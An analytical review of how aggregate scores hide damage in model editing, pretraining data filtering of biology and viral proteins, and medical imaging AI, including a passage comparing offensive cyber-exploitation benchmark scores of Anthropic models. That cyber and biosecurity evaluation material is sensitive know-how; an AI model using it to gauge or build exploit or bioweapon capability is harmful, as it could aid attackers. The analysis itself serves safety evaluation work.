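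When one of four decisions is wrong, accuracy is 75%, but the average risk depends on how confident the wrong decision was. If it was the least confident of the four, the risk is 0%, 0%, 0% and 25% as coverage grows, for an average of about 6%. If it was the most confident, the risk is 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, for an average of 52%.

The table shows Anand's results for Qwen after 1,000 edits. The noise is a random change to the same layers, matched in size to the edits. The spread is for plain false claims.

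| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread, relative to original | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Matched noise | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised the area about 20 times as much as the matched noise did. The error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Anand estimates that overall accuracy understates the harm about threefold.

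The identical MMLU scores are less impressive than four matching decimals suggest. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. If so, the model answered 251 correctly both times, but they may not have been the same questions.

Perplexity nearly tripled, however, so one aggregate score did change. Anand replies that noise strong enough to raise perplexity to 25.97 cut MMLU to 0.3725 but increased the area by only 0.088. That is still most of the 0.107 increase from gentle LoRA. By this measure, gentle LoRA looks 20 times as harmful as noise that leaves MMLU about the same, but only 1.2 times as harmful as noise that raises perplexity by a similar amount. A developer who checked perplexity would have had good reason to investigate this model further.

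MEMIT is better evidence of damage that the aggregate scores miss. It raised the model's perplexity by only 17% and lowered its MMLU score by about two points, yet it increased the area more than even the harshest noise did. On the median question, gentle LoRA made the model rely more on its memory, while MEMIT made it rely more on the document. A score for average trust in documents would therefore have fallen for LoRA and risen for MEMIT, although both methods made the model worse at telling good documents from bad.

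Anand also let the models answer freely, with documents from a search tool. The collection held a correct, an outdated and a deceptive document for every question, plus 600 others. Each search returned all three of the question's documents, which made the test harsh, and every model received the same results. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after gentle LoRA and to 45.4% after MEMIT. The log-odds scores predicted which facts would fail moderately well for LoRA (AUC 0.701) and hardly at all for MEMIT (0.513), so they are more useful as a warning about a model as a whole than about any single answer.

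It's harder to say how large the effect is in general. On Mistral-7B, gentle LoRA raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149, depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. Even the smallest rise was more than ten times the largest rise from matched noise.

### Perfect edit success in a ruined model

AlphaEdit's MMLU score in the table is close to guessing. Anand tested five pairings of a model with an editing method, and three scored near that level after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.3%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.3%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and Anand describes locality as unremarkable. In these runs, the broad average showed damage that the scores designed for editing missed.

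A single run can also misrepresent a method. Qwen edited with AlphaEdit scored 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.8% on MMLU with the same edits in three different orders. With larger batches of 200 edits, it scored 57.5%, not far below its 62.8% before editing.

Anand's smaller text sample probably wasn't the main cause of the collapse with AlphaEdit. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use this sample to estimate which old facts to protect, and Anand had reduced it from 100,000 passages to 20,000. Jeong and colleagues used the full 100,000 with AlphaEdit on the same model, and the model's average over five general benchmarks still fell from 54.8 to 18.9 after 1,000 CounterFact edits.

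In their runs, though, locality was only 20%, which did reveal the problem. The difference may come from how strictly each paper measured locality. Jeong and colleagues count any change in the model's top choice of token. The original CounterFact test only compares the old answer with the new one, so a model that picked between them at random would still pass half the time. Anand gives no locality figures, so we can't tell whether the stricter measure would have caught these collapses too.

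### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Edit success covers only questions to which the new answer is correct. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added questions to which that answer is wrong. After editing a model to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, they had it complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact shouldn't continue with "English".

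The experiments covered 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, on two models and four datasets. For Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, the edited models gave the new answer to 96–98% of the ordinary prompts and 67–77% of the negated ones. On zsRE, 83–89% of the negated prompts got the new answer. Editing with the negated sentence had a similar effect. A model edited to complete "is not" with "English" usually completed "is" with "English" too.

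Liu and colleagues conclude that the methods tie a name to an answer and largely ignore the words in between. Their claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets overstates their results. On the fourth dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, the same Llama model gave the new answer to only 4–8% of the negated prompts, against 65–78% of the ordinary ones. Some of the failures on the other datasets may also not be caused by editing. An unedited model could sensibly complete the sentence about Darrieux with "English", since she spoke French, but this is unlikely to account for rates above 80%.

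The other test avoids this problem by turning each new fact into a statement and asking the model whether it is true or false. When MEMIT was used to edit Qwen2.5 on CounterFact, edit success was 93.4%, but the edited model called only 37.3% of the new facts true, so it could complete a sentence with the new answer and then call the same fact false.

### New cancer trials

Facts about an actress are easy to score, but a failed update matters more in medicine. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, built a benchmark from 6,196 comparisons of cancer treatments in published studies. A typical update is that one drug combination is inferior to another for colon cancer after surgery. They fed 283 updates from 2025 onwards to five models in weekly batches, using twelve methods, and tested each update in several ways:

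- the original three-way question (superior, inferior or no difference)
- the same question in other words
- the question with the two treatments swapped
- an open-ended comparison
- a request for a treatment recommendation that doesn't mention the comparison

The original question corresponds to edit success, and the gains shrank as the tests differed more from it. MEMOIR, which stores edits in an added memory, improved by 60 points on the original question, 51 on the reworded one and 14 on the swapped one, but did slightly worse than before the update on open-ended comparisons and recommendations. Continued training with LoRA and similar methods gained 49, 36 and 19 points on the first three tests and almost nothing on the last two, where no method made a meaningful improvement.

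The models improved by 20 to 50 points on the open-ended tasks when the right evidence was in the prompt, so the tasks weren't simply too hard. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers, which could be a weakness, but its grades for the comparisons correlated at 0.83 with the consensus of two clinicians.

To test for side effects, Thede and colleagues asked about a different condition within the same group of cancers. MEMIT and AlphaEdit substantially damaged these neighbouring facts, while continued training damaged them slightly. The two editing methods also lowered scores on open-ended comparisons, by as much as 59 points. GRACE, which stores replacement activations for the edited prompts, left neighbouring facts almost untouched. But its gain of 46 points on the original question shrank to half a point when the question was reworded, so it had hardly changed the model's knowledge.

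Locality on general facts would have been a poor predictor of these results. When Thede and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with facts from Wikidata, MEMIT's locality fell by only 1.9 points. A hospital relying on that figure could have expected its model to retain its other oncology facts.

### Uneven effects on different people

Ordinary locality scores count every unintended change equally, whoever it concerns. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, split the changes by race, region and gender. Their dataset contains 3,516 edits to facts about people. One edit changes the mother tongue of Thomas Stieltjes from Dutch to English. They then tested other people whose mother tongue really is English, such as Barack Obama, and measured

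$$D = \left[P(\text{English}) - P(\text{Dutch})\right]_{\text{after}} - \left[P(\text{English}) - P(\text{Dutch})\right]_{\text{before}}$$

A negative $D$ means that the model has become less confident in the right answer. $D$ can therefore detect changes that accuracy would miss, but it can be negative even when the model makes no new errors.

MEND trains a helper network to turn an edit into weight changes. After MEND edited a random person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries, whatever their race. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model had mixed its representations of race and citizenship, and that it had seen more text about North Americans, which made facts about them harder to disrupt.

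Of the five models edited with MEMIT, Mistral-instruct had the worst side effects. Its confidence fell in 25.7% of cases when the results were split by region, 33% by race and up to 37.5% by gender. Black, East Asian and Jewish people were the most affected racial groups.

Which groups an edit harms depends on the method, the model and the property, so a developer can't learn from one paper which group to check. Constrained fine-tuning of GPT-J did the most harm to facts about people from North America and Europe, and three of the models edited with MEMIT lost more confidence about men than about women.

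### Methods that report preserved ability

Some newer methods do much better on general benchmarks. KLOD, a method from Jeong and colleagues, stops raising the probability of the new answer once it reaches 85%, and penalises changes to the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, edit success was 99.7%. The average over five benchmarks, covering arithmetic, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation, fell only from 62.1 to 60.8.

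KLOD's locality was 44.8%, far better than the 1.9% of the fine-tuning method it builds on, but more than half of the tested predictions still changed. Some of those changes may be harmless, since the measure counts any difference from the original model, including a corrected mistake. Locality on zsRE was much higher, at 86.5%.

Jeong and colleagues also ran KLOD without the penalty on the other tokens at the answer. The average over five benchmarks stayed at 60.8, while CounterFact locality dropped from 44.8% to 9.2%.

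Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, report that their method preserved nearly all general ability after 10,000 simultaneous edits, based on tests of school mathematics, sentiment and textual inference. The method doesn't change the model's weights. Instead, when a prompt names an edited subject, a small added network replaces the model's internal representation of that subject. Otherwise the original model runs unchanged. Few mathematics problems are likely to name an edited subject, so stable scores were close to guaranteed. On other facts about the edited subjects, the edits changed 26% of Llama-2's answers and about half of Mistral's.

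One comparison of editing methods ranks them by the plain average of edit success, paraphrase score and locality. After ten edits to Llama-2, GRACE scored 100, 0 and 88.3 on these measures, so its average was a respectable 62.8 even though it failed on every paraphrase. The harmonic mean, which many editing papers use, would have been zero.

Park and Jo studied masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The models' average score over six general tasks stayed within 0.5 points of the original for LLaDA and within 1.8 points for Dream. In one Dream run, the average rose from 70.5 to 71.5 while natural language inference fell from 69% to 62% and a grammar test rose from 71% to 78%. A seven-point fall could easily be chance with a hundred questions per task, but almost certainly not with a thousand.

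All six tasks have single-token answers, as do most CounterFact edits, and this hid a larger problem with the editing itself, which often fails on longer answers. In LLaDA, 454 of 500 CounterFact edits succeeded (91%), but 481 of the 500 new answers were one token long, and only 11 of the 19 longer ones succeeded. On another dataset, with 200 facts for each length, edit success fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. The model fills in a long answer piece by piece, but Park and Jo had optimised the edit only for the case where every position was blank. When they also optimised for partly filled answers, success on four-token answers rose to 73%.

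## Capabilities withheld during training, scored skill by skill

Unlearning and editing change a finished model, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to limit cybersecurity skills during training in models it sells to the public. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber skills, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, describes a milder approach, in which the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. The company thought any such skill probably came from general improvement.

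### How close Opus 5 comes to Mythos 5

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, which it offers only to a few trusted partners. Two of the tests give partial credit. The first, OSS-Fuzz, covers about 830 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw by itself and build an attack on it. The model scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error, 0.4 to 0.8 for increasing control over the program's memory, and 1.0 for controlling which instructions the program runs.

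In the second test, Firefox 147, the model starts from 50 categories of known crashes in an old version of the browser and gets five attempts at each. It scores 0.5 for controlling a register (a small storage slot in the processor) and 1.0 for a working exploit (an attack that runs code the model chooses). The test leaves out the browser's other defences, so a full score doesn't mean the model could break into a real browser.

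The table also includes ExploitBench, which counts up to 16 signs of progress on each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and CyScenarioBench, which has nine simulated operations with many stages. The last column and the Firefox means are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 relative to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
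| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Firefox: mean score | 0.388 | 0.698 | 0.892 | 78% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 59% |
| ExploitBench: mean signs of progress | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 94% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |

Depending on the row, Opus 5 is almost level with Mythos 5 or has less than a third of its ability. On Firefox the mean falls between the two grades because it is a blend of them. If $A$ is the share of attempts with any progress, $F$ the share with a full exploit, and $v$ the credit for partial progress, the mean is

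$$S = F + v\,(A - F)$$

Anthropic's scale sets $v$, the credit for a partial exploit, at 0.5, which puts Opus 5 at 78% of Mythos 5. With $v = 0.1$ it would be at 63%, and with $v = 0.9$ at 93%. These differences come only from the choice of $v$, a judgment that readers who see only the mean accept without knowing it.

The mean would be even less useful on OSS-Fuzz, where full exploits are so rare that turning nine plain crashes into full exploits would raise it by less than 0.01. The gap also looks small in percentage points. Mythos 5 produced 13 full exploits and the other model four, a more than threefold difference, but these are 1.6% and 0.5% of the targets, only about one point apart. With counts this small, some of the difference could be luck. If the two models succeeded on entirely different targets, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. The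 Firefox result, 131 full exploits against 221 in 250 attempts, is much stronger evidence of a difference.

Anthropic concludes from both tests that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. That conclusion is fair for OSS-Fuzz, where the model has to find the flaw, but not for Firefox, where the model is given crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found. A model earns partial credit on Firefox by picking a usable crash and taking the first step towards an exploit. Of the attempts that got that far, Opus 5 completed the exploit in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

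The time limit also matters. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 known vulnerabilities, Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 when both have two hours but falls behind when they have six, as thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5*.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached a different overall judgement. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks over many steps. Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, about as often as the other two.

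The choice of measure also affected these results. On a better-defended network that no model has beaten, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on its best attempt, one step further than any other model, but it averaged fewer steps than either Mythos model. On a simulated industrial plant, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished.

The institute's judgement is consistent with Anthropic's exploit scores. The institute's ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and a model succeeds by linking many of these weaknesses. Doing so may rarely require writing a new exploit for a memory error, the skill on which Opus 5 trails most. The institute also limited its conclusion to small company networks with weak security, where the attacker already has access.

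### Why the omission may not explain the gap

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic presents Opus 5's missing exploits as a deliberate outcome, but the reported results don't show whether leaving out training on cyber tasks caused the gap. Testing that would require a second Opus 5, trained on cyber tasks but otherwise identical, and Anthropic reported no such model. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute because it differs in far more than that training, and Anthropic called it the most capable model it had ever trained when it was new.

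A general difference in ability could produce the same pattern. Suppose an exploit takes five more steps after a model first makes progress, and one model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the other 99.6%. The first finishes $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of its exploits and the second $0.996^5 = 98\%$, almost exactly the Firefox rates. The five steps are invented, but the example shows that a modest, general weakness can look like a missing skill when a test requires many steps in a row.

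The comparison with Opus 4.8 also suggests that withholding cyber training did little to limit the skill. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had withheld it from that model too, yet full exploits on Firefox rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. Opus 5 might have scored higher with cyber training, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

The claim about Opus 4.7 needs even more evidence because it is about a difference between skills. Anthropic said the model's cyber skills were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, but also that Opus 4.7 was less broadly capable. A weaker model is usually worse at hacking along with everything else. To show a differential reduction, the developer would have to train a copy without the intervention and find that the intervention lowered cyber scores more than other scores.

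In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. This doesn't settle the question either, because those two models differ in more than their cyber training.

### Biology removed from a small model

Proper controls are more practical with smaller models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology, which makes up 3.7% of the text. Their baseline was the same model trained on all the text.

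The experiment tested two filters. The weak filter drops every article that Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology. The strict filter also drops medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because articles on those subjects contain a lot of biology. Both filtered models train for as many steps as the baseline, so they see more of the remaining text than it does.

Their own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), keeps the biology articles but confines what the model learns from them to a small reserved part of each layer, made up of one of 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Training on an article labelled as biology updates only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, training switches off the reserved weights so that the model learns to work without them. The rest of the text trains the whole model in the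 usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues measured the prediction loss separately on biology, on the three adjacent subjects, and on general subjects such as culture and history. Raw losses are hard to interpret, so they converted them into computing power. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss $\ell$ to training compute $C$:

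$$\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C'}{C} = 1 - \left(\frac{\ell}{\ell'}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\ell$ and $C$ are the baseline's loss and compute, $\ell'$ is the changed model's loss, and $C'$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach $\ell'$. A 95% penalty on biology means the model predicts biology text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute. A negative penalty means the model does better than the baseline.

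| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The last two columns rank the methods in almost opposite orders. A developer who checked only general subjects would choose the strict filter, which appears to have improved the model. But that filter did the most harm to the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where it scored no better than an unfiltered model trained with a third of the compute. The strict filter raised the biology penalty by only one point over the other filter. SGTM removed more biology than either filter and kept more adjacent knowledge than the strict one, but it was the only method that made the model worse at general subjects.

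These percentages are larger than the changes in loss they represent. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a loss 5% above the baseline would count as a 39% penalty. On the same assumption, the weak filter would raise the loss on biology by about 35%. Since biology is 3.7% of the text, this would add only about 1.3% to the loss on Wikipedia as a whole, and the improvement of nearly 1% on general subjects would cancel most of it. The removal could therefore be almost invisible in a single loss for all of Wikipedia.

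Even the loss on biology alone is an average over tokens, so a few badly mispredicted words could raise it while the model still predicted the rest well. Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss of each token and found that SGTM had made biology tokens in general moderately harder to predict, which rules out a few extreme words as the explanation. But the plot mixes all biology topics, so some may have been affected much more than others. A model that had lost most of its zoology but kept its microbiology might produce a similar curve.

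Knowledge can also survive because no classifier catches every relevant document. To measure this effect, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and hid the label on some of the Spanish text. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens that training did not confine. It ended up knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, larger ones leaked less.

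SGTM could in principle supply the comparison missing for Opus 5, because one training run produces a model that can be tested before and after its reserved weights are zeroed. With the standard settings, the model was already bad at biology before zeroing, with a penalty of 85%. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% before zeroing and 88% after, which makes the comparison much more useful.

All these models are tiny by current standards and too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Prediction loss is only an indirect measure of whether a model can answer biology questions.

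### Biology filtered from a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked at a scale where WMDP is usable. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only how they filtered the text. They made a blocklist of 6,178 terms from papers related to biological threats. The strong filter discards any document that contains at least two of these terms, which removes about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the higher-quality text used in the final stage. The weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier checks the flagged documents and restores many of them.

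Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, better than either filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, so those 405 can be answered from the options alone. The other 868 are a better test of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also made a 1,076-question version, which they call cloze, that never shows the model the options side by side. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and takes the most probable one as its choice.

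| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Questions without shortcuts | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Guessing gives 25% in every column. On the questions without shortcuts, both filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. On the cloze questions, the strong filter left no margin and the weak filter left about a sixth. So the same filtering removed about half of the targeted knowledge or nearly all of it, depending on the question format.

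It is unclear which format measures knowledge more accurately. Multiple-choice scores may be too high because models can rule out implausible options. The cloze test may miss knowledge that a model has, since it is hard enough that even the unfiltered model beats guessing by only 11 points. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on such questions, both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same.

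The strong filter looks more effective than the weak one on all questions and on cloze, but less effective on questions without shortcuts. I would not read much into this reversal, because the difference is only seven right answers out of 868. The published scores for the strong filter are also slightly inconsistent. They imply 199 right answers on questions with shortcuts and 301 on those without, for a total of 500, but the overall score implies 508.

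The average for general ability can also mislead. With the weak filter, the average over four benchmarks rose from 56.1% to 57.9%. Nearly all of that gain came from a seven-point rise on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag scores each moved by less than half a point. LAMBADA scores also rose by eight to ten points after the extra multiple-choice training, so they seem to react strongly to changes that have little to do with knowledge. With the strong filter, the average fell by only half a point, while the MMLU score fell by 1.7 points.

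O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU to look for collateral damage. One part covers high-school and college biology, which they wanted to keep, and the other covers the 53 subjects outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because these overlap with WMDP. That is reasonable for a test of unrelated knowledge, but it means the split doesn't measure harmless virology, where unlearning did so much damage to Zephyr. Clinical knowledge and professional medicine are in the second part, where law, history and dozens of other subjects dilute their scores.

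Filtering may well damage a model's medical knowledge. A published sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and the strong filter discards any document that contains two such terms. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

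### Viral proteins, family by family

Treating biology or virology as a single target can hide uneven removal of the skills within it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. They trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

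One of their tests measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations. For each of 31 laboratory datasets on viral proteins, they calculated the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124. The row for other families is calculated from the rest.

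| Virus family | Datasets | Mean change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae (includes HIV) | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae (includes dengue) | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (includes influenza) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (infect bacteria) | 5 | −0.010 |
| Other families | 8 | −0.087 |
| All | 31 | −0.124 |

Retroviridae account for a fifth of the datasets but more than half of the total fall in performance. They are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident that performance fell, since the estimate for Flaviviridae is based on three datasets and its confidence interval just includes zero. The filter had hardly any effect on the influenza family, which has more datasets than any other, but a developer who saw only the average might conclude that it had moderately weakened the model on viruses in general.

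Even so, the filtered model may be poor at influenza proteins, because the unfiltered model may already have been poor at them and had little performance to lose. Results from the basic task of filling in amino acids give some support to this explanation. Retroviridae, the family that the unfiltered model predicts best, account for about 78% of the lost performance among the better-sampled families. Families with better original performance also tended to lose more, even when Maiwald and colleagues estimated the two from separate halves of the data to avoid a spurious link. A table of changes by subgroup should therefore include the original scores, because a change near zero can mean either that the model kept a skill or that it never had it.

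Whether the filter appears to work also depends on the task and the size of the model. Filtering made models worse at filling in viral amino acids at every size. It made them worse at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch each other only from 150 million weights upwards, and at predicting mutations only from 650 million. Testing a 150-million-weight model on mutations alone would therefore have shown no significant effect. The loss grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral ones.

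Separate scoring showed little change on non-viral proteins, where the loss moved by at most 0.008 nats (the unit of prediction loss) at any model size. On viral proteins, the loss rose by 0.161 nats for the 650-million-weight model with the widest filter. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance variation between training runs.

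The widest filter removed about 42 times as many sequences as one that targeted only viruses infecting humans. In the model with 650 million weights, however, it raised the average viral loss only 1.6 times as much. When a filter removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families.

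## Hidden subgroup failures in clinical AI

Researchers in medical imaging found serious subgroup failures in systems with good overall scores before most of the experiments on unlearning and editing. The medical cases are a useful comparison because hospitals use some of these systems, and a failure may mean that a sick patient goes home without treatment.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

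*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. The model was developed using a public collection of 112,120 images, and its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to earlier published results. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a visible drain and 0.77 for those without one.

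A chest drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, so a doctor has already diagnosed any patient who has one, and software that finds the pneumothorax again is of little use. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so a hospital would want the software to find the patients without a drain, but they made up only 20% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The overall AUC therefore mostly measured how well the model recognised patients who were already being treated.

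The published figures don't quite fit together. Both groups consist of sick patients, so a tester can compare each with the same X-rays of people without a pneumothorax. In that case the overall AUC is a weighted mean after all:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_g \frac{P_g}{P}\,\text{AUC}_g$$

where $P_g$ is the number of sick patients in group $g$ and $P$ is the total. This gives $0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.77 = 0.91$, not 0.87. One possible explanation is that the two groups had different comparison images. A gap of 0.17 is too large for this to change the conclusion.

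The experiment also doesn't prove that the model relied on the drain, because doctors tend to drain the larger collapses, which are easier to see even without one. Under either explanation, the model is weak on untreated patients.

### Four possible causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, in which a class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. They propose four causes. The subgroup may be rare, its labels may often be wrong, or its visible signs may be subtle. The model may also rely on a spurious cue that accompanies the disease in the data but isn't part of it, such as the chest drain used to treat pneumothorax.

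In their hip-fracture data, the model missed rare and subtle fractures more often. It detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These rates imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical. Cervical fractures, an eighth of the total, therefore accounted for more than half of the misses.

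*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can fail on a group of patients because the group is rare. Training minimises the average error over all patients, and learning the signs of a group that makes up 2% of them lowers that average very little. Averaging therefore contributes to the failure as well as hiding it.

Rarity alone does not make a model fail on a subgroup, though. In a third dataset, of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", 11% of cases contained metal hardware such as screws. The AUC for these was 0.98, against 0.91 overall. Worn joints were the most common abnormality, at 43%, and had the lowest AUC, 0.76. Only 60% of the worn joints had originally been labelled abnormal, so the model learned to treat many of the others as normal.

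Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't vary one cause at a time. Worn joints had both poor labels and subtle signs, while the drained lungs were common, easy to recognise and well labelled. The four causes are plausible, but these experiments can't show how much each one contributes. The low score on worn joints matters little to patients because the finding is rarely urgent.

### A hip-fracture model that beat radiologists

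Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues later audited the same hip-fracture model more fully in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2022). They tested the model and five radiologists on 400 X-rays from Adelaide, half of them with a fracture. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%.

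A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed several unusual bones, then searched the whole set for similar ones. There were six, from patients with Paget's disease (which leaves bones misshapen) or a badly deformed hip joint. The model got three of the six wrong.

If ten errors fell at random among 400 X-rays, the chance that three or more would land in a given group of six is about 1 in 4,600. But the radiologist picked this group after seeing the errors, and anyone who looks at enough groups will find one that does badly by luck. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, but say the purpose is to discover possible dangers. I think that is fair, as long as nobody quotes the 50% as the model's error rate for Paget's disease.

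The audit also found a problem unrelated to patient type. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the AUC was still 0.980, but the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Its sensitivity (the share of fractures it caught) had fallen from 95.5% to 75%, which the audit describes as clinically unusable. The AUC hardly moved because it depends only on the order of the scores, while sensitivity depends on the threshold above which the software reports a fracture. To get sensitivity back above 95%, the testers had to lower that threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which produced more false alarms.

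For the same reason, a subgroup can have a perfect AUC and still contain a missed case. The model missed one badly displaced fracture that a person would easily see, although its AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. This can happen if the fracture scores above every normal hip but below the decision threshold.

Subtle fractures were the only type on which the radiologists had a higher AUC than the model, at 0.982 against 0.964. There were only nine subtle fractures, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A real difference would matter because subtle signs are the main reason up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture have no diagnosis after the first X-ray.

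### Ill patients with a clean result

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked at groups of people instead of types of disease. They trained models on each of three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. The models' AUCs, averaged over all labels, ranged from 0.805 to 0.859. One label, "no finding", means that the X-ray shows no disease. A group's underdiagnosis rate is the share of its ill members whom the model labels "no finding".

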